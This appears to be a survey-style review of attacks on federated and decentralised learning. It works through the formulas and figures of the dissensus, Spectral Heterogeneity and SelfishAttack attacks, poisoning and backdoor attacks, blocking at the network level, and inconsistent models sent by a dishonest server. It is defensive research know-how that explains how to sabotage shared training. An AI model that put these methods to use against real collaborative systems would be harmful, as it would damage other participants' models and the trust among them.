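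For training, they raised the attack strength to 1.5. They used a dumbbell-like network of 11 honest participants and zero to three Byzantine ones, and trained on MNIST for 1,500 rounds with self-centred clipping. They adjusted the weights to keep the spectral gap constant while the Byzantine weight rose to at most 0.5. Accuracy fell markedly as the Byzantine weight grew. When that weight was high, the average of all honest models did worse than the average within either cluster. Averaging nearby models usually does no harm, so this suggests that the two clusters had settled on different solutions to the same task, which is what the attack is meant to achieve.

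In another experiment, He and colleagues arranged five honest participants in a ring and gave each two Byzantine neighbours. Each participant therefore combined three honest updates, including its own, with two Byzantine ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) sometimes withstood the attack. But when one participant was given a third Byzantine neighbour, making it the most exposed, training failed for the entire ring under either rule. Self-centred clipping withstood the attack in both cases, but the test was easy because the clipping radius was only 0.1 and, with IID data, each participant could learn the task alone.

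### Finding the weakest seam

Dissensus pushes each participant away from its immediate neighbours, regardless of the effect on the wider network. Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that accounts for the shape of the whole network. It uses the Laplacian, a matrix that describes which participants are linked.

A small dumbbell network, for example, has two triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, joined by a single link between C and D. Its Laplacian matrix has one row per participant, with the participant's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 in each neighbour's column and 0 elsewhere. The row for C is (−1, −1, 3, −1, 0, 0). Multiplying this row by the six participants' models gives 3x_C − x_A − x_B − x_D, the sum of C's differences from its neighbours. In an averaging round, each participant computes this sum for itself and subtracts a fraction η of it from its model.

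An eigenvector of the Laplacian is a pattern of values that the matrix rescales without changing its shape. If the scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is μ, each averaging round multiplies that pattern by 1 − ημ. Perfect agreement has an eigenvalue of 0 and never fades. The pattern with the smallest eigenvalue above 0 is called the Fiedler vector, and here it is proportional to

(1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1)

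The Fiedler pattern is positive on one triangle and negative on the other. Its eigenvalue is 0.44, while all other patterns of disagreement have eigenvalues of 3 or more. With η at 0.22, about the largest value that the analysis of Gaucher and colleagues allows, each round removes 10% of the Fiedler pattern but at least 66% of any other. After ten rounds, 36% of the disagreement between the triangles remains, but almost none of the disagreement within them.

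Their attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, adds to this slowest-fading pattern. The attacker multiplies each honest model by that participant's entry in the Fiedler vector e and adds up the results, which gives roughly the difference between the two clusters. It then pushes participant i along that difference, in proportion to i's own entry:

a_i = e_i · Σ_k e_k · x_k

The attacker sends receiver i the message x_i + ζ_i · a_i, choosing the strength ζ_i separately for each receiver. The table compares the two attacks' pushes, a_i, before scaling by ζ_i, so only their signs and relative sizes matter.

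| Participant | Model | Dissensus push | Spectral Heterogeneity push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3 | −3.3 |
| B | 3 | +3 | −3.3 |
| C | 2 | −6 | −1.9 |
| D | 8 | +6 | +1.9 |
| E | 7 | −3 | +3.3 |
| F | 9 | +3 | +3.3 |

Dissensus pushes B up and E down, each towards the opposite triangle, because it is also designed to widen the gaps within each triangle. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes the whole left triangle down and the whole right triangle up.

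Gaucher and colleagues derive both attacks by finding the small push that most increases the differences between linked participants. If only the next round counts, the solution is dissensus, which amplifies each pattern in proportion to its eigenvalue μ and so favours the patterns that averaging removes fastest. If the attacker wants the largest difference s rounds later, each pattern is also multiplied by (1 − ημ)^(2s+1). As s grows, the Fiedler pattern outweighs all the others. The derivation leaves out the receivers' defences, so the attacker has to choose the strength ζ_i separately.

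Spectral Heterogeneity also requires more knowledge than dissensus. The attacker must know the full graph of honest participants and all their current models, not just the models of the receiver's honest neighbours.

### How the attacks compare

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx first tested their attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, in *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper. They trained 26 honest participants on MNIST for 200 rounds. The participants formed two fully connected clusters of 13, and each also had links to eight members of the other cluster and to six Byzantine participants. Every rule withstood the attacks that ignore the topology. Under Spectral Heterogeneity, training failed with MoNNA, a rule that discards the most distant updates, while self-centred clipping did about as well as the paper's new rule.

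The later version used the same honest network with more uneven data, 300 rounds and one to eleven Byzantine neighbours per participant. This time Spectral Heterogeneity did more damage than dissensus to self-centred clipping and to two rules that discard outliers. The paper's own rule, CS+, held up well. It clips with a radius set from the distances to a participant's neighbours and an assumed limit on the Byzantine weight.

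To make the comparison fair, Gaucher and colleagues searched for the most damaging attack strength against each receiver and each rule. A rule that discards outliers will remove a badly tuned message, which makes the rule look safer than it is. They also adapted two attacks designed for servers, centring each message on the receiver's own model instead of the average of all models, so that the receiver is less likely to clip it.

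However, each training experiment used only one random seed, and an attack that targets where the network is most weakly connected should do best on a network of two clusters. Every honest participant also had the same number of Byzantine neighbours, so the experiments show how to split a network but not how an attacker with a few links might harm one member. Models can differ considerably and still classify images about equally well, and in tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, effects on training loss did not always carry over to accuracy on new images, particularly under these two attacks.

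Dissensus is still used as a test attack. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* applies it to networks with fixed links and reports both the average accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-off participant, which makes harm to a single participant visible.

Gabrielli and Tolomei study where to place attackers, a question that Gaucher and colleagues left open. Their main attack on accuracy pushes all receivers in one fixed direction, so it moves honest participants together more than apart. Across six kinds of network with plain averaging, five attackers lowered average accuracy by 13.1 to 19.8 percentage points from random positions and by 20.5 to 21.3 points from optimised positions. These figures cannot be ranked against those for Spectral Heterogeneity, which was tested against robust rules with attackers next to every participant. The two methods could still be combined, using the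 placement method to position the attackers and Spectral Heterogeneity to determine what they send.

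## How can participants keep others' models worse than their own?

A dissensus attack does nothing to improve the attacker's own model and may even damage it, because the attacker's neighbours send their spoiled models back in the next round. It is therefore a poor strategy for a participant that wants to use the trained model. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, 2023) describes an alternative called SelfishAttack, in which a group of selfish participants share their true models with one another and send altered ones to everyone else. They aim to learn more than they could by training only among themselves, and to end up with more accurate models than the other participants.

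Competition gives participants a motive to make others' models worse. Banks that jointly train a fraud detector, or hospitals that jointly train a diagnostic model, also compete for customers or patients, and the one with the better model may earn more. Participants who attack their competitors are already legitimate members of the network. They also have a reason to limit the damage, because they need useful updates from the participants they attack.

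Selfish participants can also gain an advantage when a server sends everyone the same model. In *FairRFL Fair and Robust Federated Learning in the Presence of Selfish Clients* (2026), a selfish participant increased the model's accuracy on its own data by up to 39% and more than quadrupled the variance in accuracy between participants. Without a server, the selfish group can give each rival a different, worse model.

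### Two goals in one formula

In each round, the group decides separately for each victim v which model, y, the victim should hold after combining its updates. It compares y with two other models. One is x_v, the model that the victim has just trained. The other is h, the model that the victim would get by combining only the honest updates, including its own. The group chooses the y that minimises

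‖y − x_v‖² − λ · ‖y − h‖²

The first term represents the group's aim of continuing to learn from the victim. The victim's model contains what it has learned from its own data, so a victim that stays close to that model will send something useful in the next round. The second term represents the aim of harming the victim. Because of its minus sign, the group's score improves as the victim moves further from the result that honest cooperation would give. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much harm counts relative to usefulness.

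If λ is below 1, the best value for each parameter is

y = (x_v − λ · h) / (1 − λ) = x_v − (λ / (1 − λ)) · (h − x_v)

The second version shows that the victim starts from its own model and moves away from the honest result. Under plain averaging the group could impose any value, but to avoid easy detection it keeps y between the smallest and largest honest values of that parameter. If the formula gives a value outside this range, the group uses the nearer end of it.

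Suppose the victim holds 2, three other honest participants hold 0, 4 and 6, and a fifth participant is selfish. The honest average h is 3. With λ = 0.5, the best value for the selfish participant to move the victim to is (2 − 1.5)/0.5 = 1. The formula being minimised equals −1 there, compared with −0.5 at either 0 or 2. To move the victim to 1, the selfish participant sends −7, because (2 + 0 + 4 + 6 − 7)/5 = 1.

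| λ | Victim ends at | Selfish participant sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −7 |
| 2/3 or more | 0 | −12 |

With λ = 0, the victim stays at its own model and learns nothing, as in the sandtrap. So the term meant to keep victims useful is enough to isolate them. A larger λ drives the victim backwards, as a strong dissensus attack does. The −7 in the table is exactly what a dissensus attacker would send at strength 2.25.

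At λ = 1 the squared terms in y cancel and the formula becomes a straight line, so the best value is always at one of the limits. The group chooses the upper limit if the victim's own value is above h and the lower limit otherwise. When λ is above 1, harm outweighs usefulness, and the best value is whichever limit is further from (x_v − λ · h)/(1 − λ). This can change the direction of the attack. If the victim holds 2 and the others hold 0, 1 and 9, the honest average is still 3. At λ = 1 the group moves the victim to 0, which is on the same side of the average as the victim's own value. At λ = 2 it moves the victim to 9, which is further from the average but also much further from the victim's own value.

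### Building the messages

Against plain averaging, all but one of the selfish participants send the target value, and the last sends whatever makes the average equal that target. With two selfish participants in the running example, one would send 1 and the other −7. They could achieve the same result less conspicuously by sending −3 each. The limits on y apply only to the victim's new model, so the messages can lie well outside the honest range.

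The median limits what the group can do. With honest values of 0, 2, 4 and 6 and one selfish value, the median lies between 2 and 4 whatever the selfish participant sends. The selfish participant cannot reach the target of 1, so it sends 2, which makes the median 2. The victim already held 2, so it is isolated but not driven backwards. A victim that held 6 would be harder to isolate, because the median would bring it down to 4 or lower.

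If the total number of values is odd, every selfish participant can send the target. If it is even, the median is the average of the two middle values, and the selfish participants have to control one of them. Suppose the honest values are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and two selfish participants want a median of 6.5. One sends 7 and the other sends a value above 10, such as 11. The middle values are then 6 and 7, which average 6.5. This is the method in the 2023 version of the paper. In the version that Jia and colleagues published in 2025, the second participant sends 6.5 instead of 11, which gives a median of 6.25 and misses the target.

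Against the trimmed mean, a selfish participant can shift the victim's average by sending a value that the victim discards. Jia and colleagues assume that each victim drops as many values at each end as there are selfish participants, which favours the victim because it would not normally know that number. In the running example, the selfish participant sends −1. The victim drops −1 and 6 and averages 0, 2 and 4, which gives 2. If it had trimmed only the honest values, it would have dropped 0 and 6 and ended at 3. The −1 was discarded in place of the honest 0, so the 0 stayed in the average. To move the victim to a value between 2 and 3, such as 2.5, the selfish participant sends 1.5, which survives the trimming. In a larger group, some members can send values for the victim to discard while others send values that survive.

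Jia and colleagues prove that, for all three rules, the best messages minimise their formula. But the formula measures distances between models in a single round, and distance is only a rough guide to accuracy. They therefore chose λ separately for each rule, using 0 for averaging, 0.5 for the median and 1 for the trimmed mean.

### Who gains and who loses

The main experiments used 20 participants, all linked to one another. Six were selfish, the most that Jia and colleagues' assumptions allow in a network of that size. The CIFAR-10 dataset contains photographs in ten classes, which the researchers divided so that most images of a class went to the same few participants. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters grouped by writer, and Sent140 contains tweets labelled as positive or negative. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the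 difference between the figures beside them.

| Dataset | Rule | No attack | Selfish | Victims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Averaging | 62.7 | 47.5 | 32.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 64.4 | 54.3 | 42.5 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 64.4 | 59.7 | 48.4 | 11.3 |
| FEMNIST | Averaging | 79.0 | 69.7 | 57.5 | 12.3 |
| FEMNIST | Median | 79.1 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 12.8 |
| FEMNIST | Trimmed mean | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.7 | 4.5 |
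| Sent140 | Averaging | 79.1 | 79.9 | 64.7 | 15.2 |
| Sent140 | Median | 82.4 | 80.4 | 68.3 | 12.1 |
| Sent140 | Trimmed mean | 78.8 | 81.6 | 73.0 | 8.5 |

For comparison, the next table shows the accuracy that participants reach when the two groups train separately, each with plain averaging.

| Dataset | Honest participant alone | Six selfish participants together | Fourteen honest participants together |
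|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.7 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| FEMNIST | 54.5 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| Sent140 | 63.7 | 75.1 | 79.1 |

Under averaging, the victims did only one to three points better than they would have done alone, as expected, since the attack with λ = 0 amounts to isolation. Jia and colleagues' results therefore support the sandtrap's central claim in a larger network with less extreme data, at least when the victims use no defence, although the study was not designed to test it. The attack started only once learning had slowed, so the victims probably held fairly good shared models by then and lost much of what they had learned from others as they went on training on their own narrow data.

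In seven of the nine cases, the selfish participants' models were less accurate than if they had behaved honestly. Jia and colleagues argue that this loss is always smaller than the accuracy gap between the selfish participants and their victims, but averaging on CIFAR-10 is a narrow exception, with a loss of 15.2 points and a gap of 15.0. Under averaging on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, the selfish group did worse than it would have by training without the others, so it missed its first goal. It met that goal in all six cases where the victims used the median or the trimmed mean. Those rules kept the victims' models more accurate, which also made the victims' updates more useful to the attackers.

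SelfishAttack therefore makes most sense where relative position matters more than accuracy. If the six selfish participants had left to train on their own, the 14 honest ones, with more data between them, would have beaten them by 7.3 points on CIFAR-10. They stayed and attacked instead, and beat the honest participants by at least 11 points. The honest participants would have been much better off without them.

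Ordinary poisoning gives less of an advantage because it also damages the attackers' own models. Jia and colleagues adapted an older attack that pushes each victim's model as far off course as possible. Against averaging on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 16.5% for the victims and 20.7% for the selfish participants. The attackers can avoid this damage by ignoring the victims' updates. In a further comparison that tested this option, the victims used the trimmed mean and the selfish participants used averaging. The older attack then achieved a gap of 10.0 points, compared with 11.3 for SelfishAttack. The selfish participants' own accuracy differed more, at 59.7% with SelfishAttack and 54.0% with the older attack.

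The same feedback limits how much harm is worth doing. Against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, the gap grew from 6.2 points at λ = 0.5 to 11.3 at λ = 1 and then shrank as λ increased further, because the victims' models became too poor to learn from. Against the median, the gap began to shrink above λ = 0.5.

The size of the selfish group matters too, but only under some aggregation rules. Under averaging, the gap hardly changed with the share of selfish participants, as expected when a single attacker can set the result. Under the median, a larger selfish group can reach a wider range of results, and adding a sixth selfish participant to five increased the gap by about 3.6 points. The experiments have no error bars, so small differences between settings may be noise.

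### Krum, FLTrust and FLAME

Jia and colleagues also tested victims on CIFAR-10 that used Krum and two more elaborate rules, FLTrust and FLAME. FLTrust gives less weight to an update the more it differs from the receiver's own model. FLAME groups the updates by direction, keeps the largest group, shortens long updates and adds random noise. The victims' accuracy was 35.6% under Krum (a gap of 18.9 points), 46.9% under FLTrust (6.9 points) and 42.0% under FLAME (10.5 points).

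For Krum and FLTrust, the selfish participants reused the messages designed for averaging. With λ = 0, the default for averaging, five of the six selfish participants send the victim an exact copy of its own model. Krum, which keeps the update closest to the others, is then likely to pick that model, because the victim's model and the five copies have no distance between them. If it does, the victim learns nothing from the other participants, which would explain why its accuracy was so close to the 30.7% that honest participants reach alone.

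The copies should do less damage under FLTrust. They receive high trust, which reduces the weight of the honest updates but does not cancel them. The sixth message, which is meant to cancel the honest updates, is far from the victim's model and should receive little trust.

The selfish participants used a different attack against FLAME. They picked the honest models most similar to the victim's and sent messages close to those models but away from the rest. This was intended to make the victim's grouping step classify many honest models as malicious and discard them.

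The gaps under Krum and FLTrust probably overstate the effect of the attack. The selfish participants used plain averaging for their own models while the victims used the robust rule, and some robust rules perform badly on non-IID data even when everyone is honest. Part of the gaps could therefore come from the victims' choice of rule. Jia and colleagues don't report accuracy for these rules without an attack, so their results don't show how large that part is.

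### When to start, and what the group must know

The selfish participants wait until training slows down, because if they attacked early they could learn little from the victims' models. Each round, they average their training losses and record the lowest average so far. They attack once this minimum has fallen less than a tenth as much over the last 50 rounds as it did over the best earlier stretch of 50 rounds. For example, if the largest earlier fall was 0.4, they attack once the fall over the last 50 rounds is less than 0.04.

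Timing matters most under averaging, where the gap was close to zero when the group looked back over 30 rounds or fewer, but exceeded 13 points when it looked back over 50 or more. Waiting too long also leaves no gap. With a threshold of a twentieth or less instead of a tenth, the attack had not begun by the end of training under averaging or the trimmed mean.

Like the sandtrap, SelfishAttack assumes that the attackers send last. In the 2025 version, Jia and colleagues tested the attack without that advantage by having the attackers use the victims' models from the previous round. The gap on CIFAR-10 fell only from 15.0 to 14.8 points under averaging, and by similarly small amounts under the other two rules. The result for averaging is evidence that isolation works with slightly outdated information. However, the test was fairly easy because the attack begins once training has slowed, when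 models probably change little from one round to the next.

The attack also worked when only half of the participants took part in each round. The gaps were 14.9 points under averaging, 11.8 under the median and 9.0 under the trimmed mean, although the advantage took 20 to 30 rounds longer to appear.

### Networks with missing links

Most of these experiments used a complete graph, in which the selfish participants receive every honest model and know what each victim will combine. The 2025 version adds a test on a random graph where each of the 20 participants is linked to ten others. The selfish participants did not know which honest participants were linked to one another. They based their messages on the honest models they could see, and they used the method designed for averaging against all three rules.

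Under the median, the selfish participants reached 50.5% accuracy and the victims 38.8%, a gap of 11.7 points. Under the trimmed mean, the figures were 58.9% and 50.3%, a gap of 8.6. For averaging, Jia and colleagues report accuracies of 60.2% and 56.9% but a gap of 7.3 points. Those accuracies differ by 3.3, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the accuracies are correct, the attack lost most of its effect on averaging, the rule that is easiest to attack. This is plausible because selfish participants who include the wrong models in their calculation, or miss some, leave part of the honest models' influence in place or add an influence of their own.

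The random graph also makes some participants more exposed than others. An honest participant with ten neighbours has about three selfish ones on average. With equal weights, this gives a Byzantine weight of about 0.29, close to the 0.30 in the complete graph. But chance will give some participants only one selfish neighbour and others five. Jia and colleagues report only the average accuracy of all victims, so we cannot tell whether those with more selfish neighbours did worse. They also did not test sparse networks such as rings.

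The experiments also did not include an attack on a single rival. The group tailors each message to its receiver, so it could send honest messages to most participants and attack only one competitor. The group would probably lose less accuracy this way, since it would still receive good updates from everyone else.

### User Isolation Poisoning

User Isolation Poisoning, the 2026 attack by Li and colleagues, lowers accuracy across the network rather than singling out one competitor, despite its name. The attacker treats the models it receives as the nodes of a graph, linked according to how they relate to one another. It feeds this graph to a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly updates its description using those of its neighbours. A second component, an autoencoder, compresses the graph and rebuilds it. Engineers normally train autoencoders to rebuild their input accurately,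 but the attacker trains this one to maximise the error, so that the rebuilt graph misrepresents how the honest models are related. The attacker then breaks the honest models down into patterns on the original graph and reassembles them using the patterns of the distorted one, which produces a malicious update meant to raise the training loss.

The 49.5% reduction in test accuracy that Li and colleagues report on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, is relative to an earlier attack, not to an unattacked network. The earlier attack also used an autoencoder but lacked the message-passing step. In a larger network of 100 honest and 20 malicious participants, the difference between the two attacks was much smaller, at 17.9% on a ring and 10.4% on a grid.

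Li and colleagues use training loss to compare results with and without an attack. Five attackers among 40 honest participants raised the average loss from 0.2 to 0.3 on MNIST and from 8 to 11 on SVHN. With ten attackers, the loss on SVHN reached 31. The attack disrupts training, but a loss cannot be converted directly into accuracy.

The evidence that the attack escapes detection is weaker. Li and colleagues consider two checks, which compare updates by angle (cosine similarity) and by distance. In a ring with five honest and five malicious participants, their malicious updates resembled honest ones more closely than those of the two rival attacks did. But no participant in the experiments used either check to reject updates, or used a robust aggregation rule, so we don't know how many of the malicious updates a working defence would have stopped.

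The procedure Li and colleagues describe produces one update per attacker in each round, with no separate version for a chosen victim, although they write of isolating a "targeted" user and their mathematical objective refers to the loss at one honest participant. The attack did more damage on a ring than on a grid (accuracy on MNIST was 21.3% lower with ten attackers), which they attribute to each participant having fewer honest neighbours to offset the malicious updates. They report no separate accuracy for the attackers' own models, so there is no evidence that a participant could use the attack to get ahead of its rivals.

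## Can a chosen participant be attacked when a server stands in between?

The attacks described so far work by sending a victim something that nobody else receives. A participant cannot do that in plain federated learning, because the server sends everyone the same combined model. Raynal and colleagues conclude that decentralised learning can never be more robust than federated learning. But many federated systems deliberately give participants different models, outsiders can interfere with the connections, and the server may be dishonest.

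### What one update can do to everyone

An honest server does not stop a participant from cancelling other people's contributions. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, describe a "dictator" who does this when the server simply adds up the participants' gradients, multiplies the total by a step size η and subtracts the result from the shared model θ. The dictator keeps a private copy of the model it would have if it had trained alone. If the next version of that private model is a, its message amounts to

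M = (θ − a) / η

If the shared model is 5, the private one is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the dictator sends 30. The server multiplies this by the step size and subtracts the result, 3, from the shared model. The new shared model is 2 plus whatever the others contributed in that round, which the dictator removes one round later.

The dictator needs to know much less than a sandtrap attacker does. It needs only the step size, which it can estimate after one round, and it never sees an honest participant's update. However, it can only cancel everyone's contributions together, because removing one participant's share would require that participant's update, and the server passes on only the total. A server that limited the size of updates would also weaken the attack.

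A competitor can still get ahead of all the others at once. In Zhang and Ye's *FedThief* (2025), attackers upload altered updates that make the shared model worse and keep a better model for themselves.

Even a shared model can harm some participants more than others. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a malicious participant train its model to treat demographic groups unequally. A single attacker could increase the measured bias by up to 90% while overall accuracy held up. A participant whose users mostly belonged to the disadvantaged group would therefore suffer most.

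*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance with backdoors. The attackers all push the shared model towards the same backdoored model, while honest participants with varied data send updates that point in different directions and partly cancel out. With 0.5% of participants compromised, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time on 15% of the honest participants, despite robust training. Participants whose data resembled the attackers' were at greater risk, so an attacker who knew roughly what a victim's data looked like might raise the victim's risk by imitating that data. Lai and colleagues did not try to choose victims.

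### The noisy attack

To find out how much harm comes from inconsistent updates alone, Raynal and colleagues compared a server with a complete graph. Both had eight honest participants, one Byzantine participant and plain averaging, so the attacker's message had a weight of one ninth either way. They designed a simple "noisy attack" for the purpose. In the peer network, the attacker sends each participant i a slightly noisy copy of i's own update:

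(1 − ε) · x_i + ε · z

The term z is random noise between 0 and 0.01 for each parameter, and ε is 0.05. With a server, the attacker can send only one message, so it replaces x_i with the average of all the honest updates. Accuracy was lower in the peer network than in the federated model. Raynal and colleagues don't say how large the difference was, but they attribute it entirely to the attacker's ability to send different updates to different participants.

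A smaller example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose three honest participants hold 0, 3 and 9, the attacker makes a fourth, and all weights are equal. Leaving out the noise, one round gives:

| | Participant at 0 | Participant at 3 | Participant at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 3.00 | 3.71 | 5.14 |
| Server | 3.95 | 3.95 | 3.95 |

The average is 3.95 in both rows, so the attack moves the honest participants as a group by the same amount. In the peer network, the attack also keeps their models different from one another, because each participant gets its own update back and so counts its own contribution almost twice. The noise has little effect, changing any parameter by less than 0.0001 per round in the nine-participant experiment.

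With a server, returning the honest average has almost no effect, so the federated attacker behaves nearly like an honest participant. The experiment therefore shows that inconsistent updates can do harm that a single update cannot, but it does not compare the worst attack possible in each system. Under plain averaging, the worst case is severe in both, since one participant can also replace the shared model in the federated system.

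Raynal and colleagues repeated the test with self-centred clipping, using its ideal radius, and with RFA, a rule based on the geometric median. On the complete graph, accuracy now stayed above 75% and was very close to the accuracy with a server. On a ring, where each participant receives only two updates, the models were inaccurate. Raynal and colleagues state in the main text that robust aggregation is not enough to close the gap between the two systems, but their result on the complete graph suggests otherwise.

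The SelfishAttack experiments of Jia and colleagues support that statement better. Victims on a complete graph ended up with worse models than the attackers, even under the median and the trimmed mean. So robust aggregation removed the effect of one weak attack on the complete graph, but a stronger attack can still succeed there by sending participants inconsistent updates.

### When participants have their own models

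Plain federated learning trains a single model, which may serve some participants badly if their data differ a lot, so researchers have developed ways to train different models for different participants. In multi-task learning, participants train separate but related models. In personalised learning more generally, they adapt what they have learned together to their own data. Clustered learning divides them into groups and trains one model for each group. A server still coordinates the training, but an attacker can now harm some participants more than others.

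Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, presented an early attack of this kind, AT²FL, on multi-task learning. The system they attack chooses the participants' models by minimising

Σ_ℓ loss_ℓ(w_ℓ) + λ₁ · tr(W Ω Wᵀ) + λ₂ · ‖W‖²

Each w_ℓ is one participant's model, and the table W holds all of them. The first term measures how badly the models fit their owners' data. The middle term links the models through Ω, a matrix that describes how the participants are related and that the system learns during training. The last term discourages large parameters.

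The attacker picks a set of targets and a set of participants whose training data it can add fake examples to. It looks for the fake examples that will most increase the targets' losses after the system has trained on them. It starts with random examples and lets training proceed one step. Then it calculates how a small change to each fake example would affect the targets' losses, changes the examples to increase those losses while keeping their labels fixed, and repeats.

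The attack has three forms. In the direct form, the attacker poisons the targets' own data, for example by feeding false sensor readings to their phones. In the indirect form, the attacker can poison only other participants and has to reach the targets through the training process. The calculated influence of a poisoned participant s on a target t is then multiplied by Ω(t, s), the entry that relates them, so s has no calculated influence on t if that entry is zero. The hybrid form combines the direct and indirect forms.

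Sun and colleagues tested all three forms with half the participants as targets and with fake examples equal to 20% of the clean data. The first three rows of the table show classification error in per cent, and the last two show the typical error in predicted Parkinson's symptom scores. Lower is better throughout.

| Task | Participants | No attack | Indirect | Hybrid | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
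| Endoscopy images | 6 clinics | 6.9 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| Activity recognition | 30 phone users | 2.6 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| Landmine detection | 29 regions | 5.7 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Parkinson's, total score | 42 patients | 6.3 | 7.8 | 22.0 | 44.9 |
| Parkinson's, motor score | 42 patients | 4.1 | 6.9 | 17.0 | 33.0 |

The direct attack does by far the most damage, but it shows little about the server's role, because someone who can corrupt the victim's own data hardly needs the network. The indirect attack is the counterpart of the peer-to-peer attacks, and it was weak. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how closely the participants were related. The clinics had little in common and could learn well without one another, while the landmine regions were strongly correlated. The Parkinson's results fit this explanation less well. Those patients were not closely related either, yet the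 error on the motor score rose by two thirds (randomly chosen fake examples had already raised it to 5.0).

The method works for any choice of targets, including a single participant. An attacker with one target could devote all its fake examples to that participant. This might make the indirect form of the attack more effective, but Sun and colleagues did not test it.

In clustered learning, the attacker can concentrate on the victim's group. Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, assume that Byzantine participants can attack any cluster. In a system with 100 honest participants, five attackers would be less than 5% of the total, but if they all joined a cluster of ten honest participants, they would make up a third of it. Tao and colleagues propose using the median or the trimmed mean within each cluster. That should help in large clusters, but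 a participant with very unusual data may end up in a tiny one.

Recent attacks on personalised learning mostly try to reach as many participants as possible. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) got backdoors through all ten personalisation methods it tested by adjusting the trigger and the poisoned model together, although some researchers had hoped that adapting a model to local data would remove a backdoor. *DCInject* (2026) also gets backdoors past personalisation, by manipulating the constant component of an image's frequencies. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) attacks models that keep adapting to new data after training, and reports lasting damage to many honest participants. No attack from 2025 or 2026 seems to have targeted one chosen participant in personalised or clustered learning and measured the harm to that participant separately.

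Personalisation also lets participants protect themselves by relying less on others. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) varied how much participants collaborated while attackers sent reversed updates. With the largest number of attackers, full collaboration under a robust rule gave less than 50% accuracy on MNIST, which was worse than participants could achieve by training alone. Reducing collaboration recovered much of the loss. This could presumably also help a victim of the indirect attack, though a participant with little data of its own is less able to reduce its reliance on others.

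One participant can also attack another after training, without poisoning anything. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), the attacker finds inputs that its own model misclassifies, then passes them to the victim. Models trained together are often similar enough to make the same mistakes.

### Blocking messages from outside

An attacker who controls part of the network between the participants and the server, such as a router, may not need to send any updates. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who block updates from participants holding a certain class of data, so that the shared model never learns that class properly (*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*). A government might use this to stop a word-prediction model from learning a minority language.

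Encryption hides the contents of the updates, but the attacker can still see who takes part in each round. It also joins as an ordinary participant to receive the shared model, which it tests after every round on its own examples of the target class. If the model has improved, the attacker gives some credit to everyone who took part. Over many rounds, the participants who have examples of that class tend to build up the most credit, and the attacker starts blocking their updates.

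In a text-classification test, 15 of the 60 participants held the target class. With encrypted traffic, the attacker identified ten of the 15 on average after 30 rounds. Blocking the five highest-scoring participants from then on reduced the model's accuracy on that class from 53% to 6%, while blocking five participants at random had no noticeable effect. On handwritten digits, the attacker identified fewer than five of the 15 after 30 rounds, and even blocking 15 participants reduced accuracy only from 80% to 71%. Across the encrypted tests, overall accuracy fell by about 1% on average, so an operator watching only that figure could easily miss the attack.

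Severi and colleagues also propose a defence in which the server runs the same scoring procedure and doubles the chance of selecting participants who help with the class. In their main example, the attack reduced accuracy on the class from 87% to 17%, and the defence raised it to 96%. This was higher than without an attack because the class had been under-represented to begin with. But the server needs examples of the class to test on, and it must still receive updates from some of the participants who hold such examples.

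The attacks in these experiments target a kind of data, so they harm everyone who needs the model to handle that data. To isolate one known participant, an outsider could skip the scoring and block that participant's connection to the server. In a peer network, the outsider would have to block the participant's links to all of its neighbours. The participant would notice being cut off, whereas a sandtrap victim continues to receive updates.

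### A dishonest server

The server can send one participant a different model from the others, which participants cannot do. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how a dishonest server could use this to get around secure aggregation, which normally hides individual updates. The server sends the normal model to the victim and an altered one to everyone else, with parameters chosen so that training on them produces a gradient of zero. The sum of the gradients is then just the victim's gradient, from which the server can try to reconstruct the victim's data.

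This attack is meant to spy on the victim, but poisoning the victim would be easier. The server could send the victim a bad model, since participants normally install whatever they receive. It would not have to cancel anyone's updates, guess any weights or send last. *No More Guessing* (2026), which describes another privacy attack, also assumes that participants do not verify the model they receive. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that plants backdoors in language models, and points out that secure aggregation does not prevent the server from changing the final model.

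Participants can defend themselves against inconsistent models by comparing what they received. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that each participant sign a short fingerprint of the model it received and send it to the others, who stop training if any fingerprint differs. These messages pass through the server, which could forge the fingerprints unless participants know one another's signature keys in advance. The check also adds a round of communication. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) builds a similar comparison into its protocol.

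Pasquini and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the extra round. In secure aggregation, participants add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel in the sum. If each mask also depends on the model the participant received, the masks cancel only when all the models are identical, so a server that sent out different models would get a meaningless total.

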